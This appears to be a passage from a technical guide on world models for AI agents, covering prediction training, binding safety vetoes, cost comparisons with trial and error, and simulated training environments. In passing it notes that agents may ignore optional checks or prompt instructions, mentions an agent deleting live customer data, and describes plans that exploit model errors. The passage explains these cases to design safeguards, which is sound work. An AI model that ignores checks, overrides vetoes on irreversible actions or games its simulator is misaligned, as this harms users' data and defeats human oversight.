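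Some developers train the agent itself to predict the results of its actions, hoping that it will then act better. Che, Yan and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (September 2026). They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding the first for predicting the true next observation in ALFWorld, the second for matching an observation from an unrelated moment, and the third at random. All three then attempted household tasks, choosing from a list of permitted actions.

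| Training | Correct predictions | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made predictions much worse but kept 89% of the improvement in single-attempt success. Without the list of permitted actions, the agent trained on true observations succeeded in 9.0% of attempts, compared with 14.5% and 14.3% for the other two trained agents. All three kinds of training made the agents consider more alternatives and repeat themselves less, which probably explains much of the improvement.

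The audit used small language models and tested training rather than checks before acting. An agent can benefit from the training without learning to predict better, but a rule that vetoes plans still depends on correct predictions. Agima, which does use its predictions to choose actions, did much better in three of its four tasks when it received true pictures. The audit does mean that a higher success rate after world-model training isn't enough to show that the agent predicts better, so developers need to test its predictions directly before using them in a check.

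### Optional, required and binding checks

Developers can let an agent decide whether to simulate, require it to simulate at certain points, or require it both to simulate and to act on the result. Optional checks use the least compute, but the exact-copy experiment shows that agents may ignore them or use them badly. A required check works better when it compares complete plans at the start and after unexpected events, as SimAct does, than when it runs before every small action. The program around the agent should enforce the requirement, because the agent may not follow an instruction in a prompt.

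Whether the result should be binding depends on its purpose. The experiment with GPT-6 Sol tested a binding *choice*, in which the agent had to follow the plan that the simulator ranked first. This is a poor rule when the agent knows things that the forecast omits. A binding *veto* blocks only plans that the model predicts will do serious harm, and lets the agent choose among the rest. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish between world models that generate futures for an agent to choose from and ones that screen actions it has already proposed.

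The earlier formula for the value of a check can be used to decide when a veto should be binding. As before, let p = 0.05, m = 0.2, f = 0.1, G = 10 and c = 1. Suppose that, when the veto is only advice, the agent overrides 75% of the wrong rejections and 25% of the correct ones. The agent then abandons only 2.5% of good plans instead of 10%, but carries out 40% of bad plans instead of 20%. The check is worth 0.03L − 1.24 as advice and 0.04L − 1.95 as a binding veto, so the binding veto is better when L, the loss from a failure, is more than about 71.

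For irreversible actions, the loss is usually far above that point, so the agent shouldn't be able to override the veto by itself. SimAct lets an action through after blocking it three times for lack of a fresh simulation. That is sensible for a car journey, where the rule might otherwise leave the user stranded, but not for deleting a customer's data. The program should keep blocking the deletion until a new plan passes or a person with the authority to accept the loss approves it.

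## Comparing simulated checks with trial and error

Building a world model and getting an agent to use it well takes a lot of work. The alternative is trial and error, in which the agent acts and learns from the results. This avoids model error because every result comes from the environment, but the agent's mistakes have real consequences, and it learns only about what it has tried.

Developers who do build a model can use it to plan before each action, or to train a policy that later acts without consulting it. Most of the evidence on data and computing covers both uses, so the comparison has three columns:

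| | Trial and error | Planning before each action | Training a policy in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real steps needed | Usually the most | Often the fewest | Few, or only recordings of others |
| Computing | Least per real step | Heavy whenever the agent acts | Heavy in training, light afterwards |
| Delay before each action | Very short | Milliseconds to minutes | Very short |
| Final performance | High if the agent can afford enough steps | High if the model is accurate where the planner searches | High if real data keeps correcting the model |
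| Typical error | Misjudging actions it has rarely tried | Choosing a plan that works only in the model | Learning a habit that works only in the model |

### Twenty-eight hours or thirty-three minutes

Suppose a robot takes 10 steps a second. Learning a task by trial and error takes a million real steps, or about 28 hours. With a learned model, the robot needs 20,000 real steps, which take 33 minutes, and practises the other 980,000 in simulation.

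Let r be the average cost of a real step, including any damage. Let B be the cost of building and running the model, and E the later loss from its errors. The model is worth building when

980,000 × r > B + E

If B = £2,000 and there is one failure in every 10,000 real steps, trial and error causes 100 failures and the model-based method causes 2. The last column gives the value of E at which the two methods cost the same.

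| Environment | Machine time per hour | Damage per failure | Trial and error | With a model, before E | Break-even E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | £1 | £0 | £28 | £2,001 | None |
| Small robot arm | £50 | £20 | £3,389 | £2,068 | £1,321 |
| Arm beside fragile equipment | £50 | £1,000 | £101,389 | £4,028 | £97,361 |

Trial and error is much cheaper in the video game, where steps cost almost nothing, but far more expensive than using the model near fragile equipment. The difference is smaller for the small arm. If errors in the model make the trained arm fail one extra task in every 1,000, at £20 per failure, the loss averages 2p per task and cancels the £1,321 saved by using the model after about 66,000 tasks. Trial and error would have been cheaper for an arm that works longer than that, unless the arm keeps learning from real results.

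The table understates the cost of the model-based method, because agents fail most often at the start, when they have learned least. If half of the 100 failures fall within the first 20,000 steps, the model-based totals for the two arms rise to £3,028 and £52,028, which are still lower than the totals for trial and error. But if even one failure is unacceptable, the developers can't use either method as described, because both begin with real steps by an untrained agent. They then need a supplied simulator or someone else's recordings.

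### How much real data a model saves

The ratio of 50 to 1 in this example is within the range that experiments have found, though toward the high end. PETS, the method that averages the predictions of an ensemble, plans before each action and carries out only the first step of the plan. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) tested it on half-cheetah, a simulated running figure. It matched the final performance of the model-free methods Soft Actor-Critic and Proximal Policy Optimization with 8 and 125 times fewer samples, respectively. Earlier agents with neural-network models had also learned quickly but tended to perform worse in the end.

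The ratio depends on the task and on which model-free method is used for comparison. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that PETS learned to balance a pendulum in 4 episodes and a variant of it in 3, while model-free methods took over 100. When the task was pushing objects with a seven-jointed arm, SAC needed over 27 times as many episodes as the variant but achieved a slightly better final result.

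MBPO (model-based policy optimization) trains a policy inside the model instead of planning. It starts short rollouts from states the agent has actually visited, and SAC learns from the predicted steps. According to *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), MBPO performed as well on Ant, a simulated four-legged body, after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It learned to hop on one leg in the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time and to walk on two in 40. MBPO also updates its policy far more often per real step than SAC usually does, but this seems to explain little of the gain, because SAC learned only marginally faster than usual when it made about as many updates without the model's data.

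Single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. With short rollouts, the model tended to underestimate the real return, so the policy wasn't exploiting the model's errors.

Ibarz and colleagues compare two similar experiments in which real robots stacked Lego blocks. A model-free agent needed a little over two hours of interaction, and a model-based one needed about ten minutes. The gap narrows when starting positions vary more, because the model-based method needs data for each new position, while a model-free policy can share experience across positions. The model-based method also relied on knowing the exact positions of objects, which a robot outside the laboratory usually has to work out from a camera.

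DayDreamer, a 2022 project by Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, trained robots in the real world without a hand-built simulator. A four-legged robot learned a model from its own movements and practised inside that model. After about an hour, it could roll off its back, stand up and walk. Within another ten minutes, it learned to cope with being pushed.

### Computing and delay

Saving real steps usually takes more computation. MBPO makes 20 to 40 policy updates for each real step, and *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) puts the total at 2.5 to 5 times as many updates as SAC, plus a large number of rollouts. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, estimated that the original MBPO code would have needed over 100 days on a graphics card to produce the results for six tasks. Their version needed about 4 days, so much of the original running time was due to the code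 rather than the method.

A policy trained this way acts as quickly as a model-free one, but planning before every action is slower. TD-MPC2, a widely used agent with a latent model, considers 512 plans of 3 steps in each of 6 rounds. That takes 9,216 model evaluations per action, or over 92,000 a second for a robot that decides ten times a second. A large graphics card can run many of these in parallel, but the small computer inside a robot may not keep up.

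Cutting the search short can lead to worse actions. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle Trajectory Control* (2023), a planner based on PETS learned to steer a vehicle with about a hundredth of the data that SAC needed. But its steering was rather jerky because it didn't have time to examine enough plans to find fine adjustments. SAC drove well once it had enough training.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reduces the search by starting with five plans from a trained policy. The planner improves each plan with one gradient step and reuses part of its plan from the previous time step. It needs 15 model evaluations per action, compared with 9,216 for a larger search, although each evaluation takes more computation because the planner also calculates gradients. On 24 simulated control tasks, it significantly improved on the policy alone and could outperform the larger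 search.

### Does a trained agent still need to plan?

Planning before each action may add little once the agent has a good policy. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments that removed search from MuZero one stage at a time. MuZero normally uses search to choose actions during training, to work out what the policy should learn from them, and to choose actions after training. The scores below are medians across eight tasks, on a scale where 0 is an untrained policy and 100 is the full agent.

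| Where MuZero searches | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step ahead, only to compute what to learn | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Computing what to learn | 68.5 |
| Both of these, but not after training | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came from using it during training. Only two tasks gained strongly from search after training: Go on a small board, and Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-jointed pendulum. More search didn't always help. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points below the standard agent's. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised the median score by only about 2 points, so an inaccurate model wasn't the main limit. Hamrick and colleagues found that search also depends on the policy and value estimates that guide it, which can be wrong even when the model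 is accurate.

The result doesn't hold for every agent. Spieler and Behnke report that TD-MPC2 performs much better with its planner than with its policy alone. A later agent, BMPC, gets a better policy by training it to imitate the planner. The value of planning therefore depends partly on how much the policy has already learned from the planner.

These experiments measure average scores, which are a poor guide to the value of a safety check. Suppose a policy does well in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and destroys the robot in the other one. A veto that prevents this raises the average score by about 0.1%, too little to notice in a benchmark, but is still worth having if the robot is expensive. MuZero's test tasks also resembled its training tasks. When Hamrick and colleagues tested agents on unfamiliar mazes, search with the true simulator helped somewhat, but less than training on those mazes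 would have.

### When model-free learning catches up

Model-free methods now need less data than they once did. In the vehicle experiments, the model-free method REDQ needed about a tenth of SAC's data, roughly the same as MBPO, and both REDQ and MBPO ended with better results than SAC. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) describes a model-free agent that had the same number of real steps as TD-MPC2. It came within 5% of TD-MPC2's score on 8 of 12 tasks, exceeded it on 4, and ran considerably faster.

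A model-free agent may also learn to do something like planning. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) gave such an agent extra computing time before its first move in Sokoban, and the agent solved considerably more puzzles. Like other planning of this kind, this produced no predicted state to check.

Simulated practice can even prevent an agent from learning. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compared MBPO with SAC, which is the same method without the simulated data, on two collections of control tasks that use the same physics engine. MBPO beat SAC across six tasks from OpenAI Gym. But on 6 of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, MBPO never improved on a random policy, although SAC learned those 6 tasks. The simulated data must therefore have caused the failures.

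Model error explains part of this. The error in predicting the next step settled well below 25% on the Gym tasks but stayed above 25% on the six failed tasks. For the hopping robot it exceeded 100%, so even a one-step rollout was unrealistic. But several modern remedies, including ones for model error, didn't consistently fix the problem. DreamerV3, which also trains its policy on imagined rollouts, does very well on the same collection, so the failure isn't universal.

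Model-based methods have also kept improving. In May 2026, Evers, Meo and colleagues reported in *EfficientTDMPC* that their method reached BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer real steps. Its planner averages estimates over several models and several rollout lengths, so one wrong prediction is less likely to decide the plan. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that model-based methods have the advantage where real interaction is scarce or expensive, which is also where they do better in the cost example.

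### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Some agents now learn without taking any real steps of their own. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded play in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building. It learned in three stages:

1. A world model learned to predict the next video frames from the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
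2. A policy learned to imitate the recorded players, and a reward model learned to recognise completed tasks.
3. The policy practised inside the world model and improved by reinforcement learning.

The researchers then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long real games in new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%. An agent built by training a general vision-language model to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Finding a diamond takes a long chain of steps, and Dreamer 4 did it in 0.7% of games. Experienced human players find one in about 20 minutes on average, so the agent was still far behind them.

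An earlier version of Dreamer learned to find diamonds by combining trial and error with practice in a model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent in that experiment succeeded within 100 million steps, or 58 days of play at the game's usual 20 steps a second. Dreamer 4's recordings contain about 183 million frames, so it used at least as much real experience as its predecessor, but it avoided making its own mistakes in the real game. That would be a major advantage for a robot, provided that people can record enough competent behaviour.

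Recordings with actions are harder to collect than plain video, but the model may not need many. When the researchers supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, two measures of image accuracy improved at least 85% as much as when they supplied all the actions.

Training used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's specialised chips. The finished model predicts 21 frames a second on one high-end graphics card, about the speed of the game. At that speed, the 980,000 simulated steps in the robot example would take 13 hours on one card. Developers can shorten the time by adding cards, which is easier than adding robots. DINO-WM's much smaller latent model could run the same steps in about seven minutes.

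The model also takes only 9.6 seconds of play into account, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Its policy still learned useful behaviour, but checking a 20-minute plan would need a model that keeps track of what the player is carrying.

### Language-model agents that practise in simulated software

To practice on real software, a language-model agent has to click through live websites or use a test system set up separately for each kind of software. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, replaced the software with a language model. In their method, Simia-RL, OpenAI's o4-mini receives the tool descriptions, an example run and the history so far, then writes each tool's response and decides at the end whether the agent completed the task.

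They trained copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on office tasks involving one application, and tested them on tasks that combine two or three. The table gives the percentage completed:

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Then practice in the real software | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Then practice in the simulation | 64.7 | 34.5 |

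The simulation did better, probably because its feedback was more informative. When an action failed, the real software returned a short, fixed error message. In one case, the simulation instead returned a message saying that a calendar entry overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent fixed the overlap. Most of the study's percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 tasks. If the sets were that size, the simulation led real practice by only two or three tasks in each column.

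A simulator can train an agent well without being accurate. O4-mini had no access to the actual data, so it had to make up plausible details. An invented lunch break can still teach an agent to look for conflicts, but in a plan check it would cause a good plan to be rejected. Accepting plausible but wrong file contents, as Qwen-AgentWorld does, involves the same trade-off.

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a web agent with 8 billion parameters inside a model that predicts how pages change. The agent completed 31.0% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, which run on private copies of websites. WebRL, an agent that learned from runs on the websites themselves, completed 26.7%, and an agent that used a world model only to look ahead before each action completed 22.4%. An agent can both train in a model and look ahead, and this comparison doesn't show that training in a model is generally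 better, because the agents didn't all start from the same trained policy.

DynaWeb still needed real data. Agents trained only on simulated runs tended to do worse than the agent they started from, which had been trained just to imitate recorded runs. The agent did much better when real recordings made up about 40% of the training data, but adding more helped little. The world model also needed training. Success on WebArena fell from 31.0% to 20.9% when it was replaced with a general-purpose language model that hadn't been trained as a world model.

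Simulated runs of four or five steps worked best, perhaps because errors build up over longer runs. The model correctly predicted the change in 97% of cases where an action altered only part of a page. About 36% of actions led to a new page, and 12% of the model's predictions of new pages were completely wrong. If every mismatch counts as an error, the model was wrong on about 6% of steps. If errors were independent, 72% of five-step runs would have no errors, compared with 53% of ten-step runs.

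### Alternating real and simulated steps

Most practical systems combine the two methods. The oldest mixture is Dyna, Sutton's architecture from 1990, which repeats this cycle:

1. Take one real action and record the result.
2. Update the policy or value estimates from that result.
3. Update the world model from the same result.
4. Simulate several actions from states the agent has already visited, and learn from the predictions as if they were real.

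On the grid robot's wet square, driving right is worth −1 on average. With β = 0.1 as before, a model-free robot needs about 50 crossings before its starting estimate stops mattering, and it falls into the pit about five times during those crossings. A Dyna robot could cross ten times, with one fall on average, and simulate the remaining crossings with its model.

However, if none of the ten real crossings includes a slide, each simulated crossing moves the estimate closer to 10. The agent can learn more from its records by practicing in simulation, but it can discover an unrecorded slide only through another real crossing.

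### From a randomised simulator to a real robot

If people supply the simulator, the agent can practise before it takes any real steps. Developers usually don't know the exact friction, weights and delays in the real world, so they vary these values from one simulated run to the next. This method, called *domain randomisation*, trains the policy to work across a range of values.

For the braking robot, the simulator might draw the coefficient of friction from the range 0.2 to 0.8. At 2 metres per second, a policy with no information about the floor's friction has to leave at least 1.02 metres to stop, three times what it needs on a dry floor. A policy that receives measurements of how quickly the robot slows down can do better by braking gently first and then adjusting. A wider range prepares the policy for more floor conditions, but it tends to make the policy more cautious or harder to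 train.

Real trials show whether the true values lie within the chosen range. They also reveal effects the developers didn't think to vary. A policy trained on every level of friction may still fail on a sloping floor or with a dirty camera.

### Small real trials after a simulated pass

After a plan or policy passes in simulation, developers can try it in the real environment under supervision, and allow faster or riskier actions only as it succeeds. The first trials can be mild. If the braking robot's simulator assumes a dry floor, it predicts that the robot will slide 2.1 centimetres when it brakes from 0.5 metres per second. On a wet floor, the robot slides 6.4 centimetres. From this harmless slide, developers can calculate that the coefficient of friction is about 0.2. With that value, the simulator predicts the 1.02-metre slide at full speed.

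The low-speed trial works because the fault also appears at low speed, but mild trials aren't always informative. For example, deleting one test file doesn't show whether another storage volume holds live customer data.

A small number of trials will usually reveal common faults but often miss rare ones. Suppose the simulator leaves out an effect that makes 20% of real runs fail. The chance that 30 real trials all succeed is about 0.1%. If the effect makes only 1% of runs fail, the chance is 74%. By the 3/n rule, 30 successes in a row show only that the real failure rate is below about 10%. Far more runs are possible in simulation, but they would not reveal the fault because the simulator leaves out the effect that causes it.

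### Feeding real failures back into the model

A failure in a real trial is most useful if it changes the model. With a supplied simulator, developers can add the missing rule or correct a measurement. With a learned model, they can add the failed run to the training data and retrain. One failure among 20,000 recorded steps barely affects the average error, so they may need to give it extra weight. They should also keep it as a test that every later version of the model has to pass.

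The most informative failures come from plans the planner chose itself, because they show where it exploits the model's errors. Evers and colleagues point out that agents such as BMPC can miss these failures. When these agents revisit old states, they make new plans and train the policy to imitate them without carrying them out. If a new plan exploits an error in the model, real experience may never correct that error. EfficientTDMPC reduces the problem by penalising plans whose predicted value is uncertain when it revisits old states.

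Li and colleagues' survey of text world models describes training data as ranging from real runs, which are realistic but expensive, to entirely synthetic ones, which are cheap. Real failures are among the most expensive data, so it makes sense for developers to use failures that have already happened to someone else. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, other companies could add to their own test copies a storage volume that serves a live database and an access token that can delete the volume. Their agents would then first encounter the situation where a deletion does no harm.
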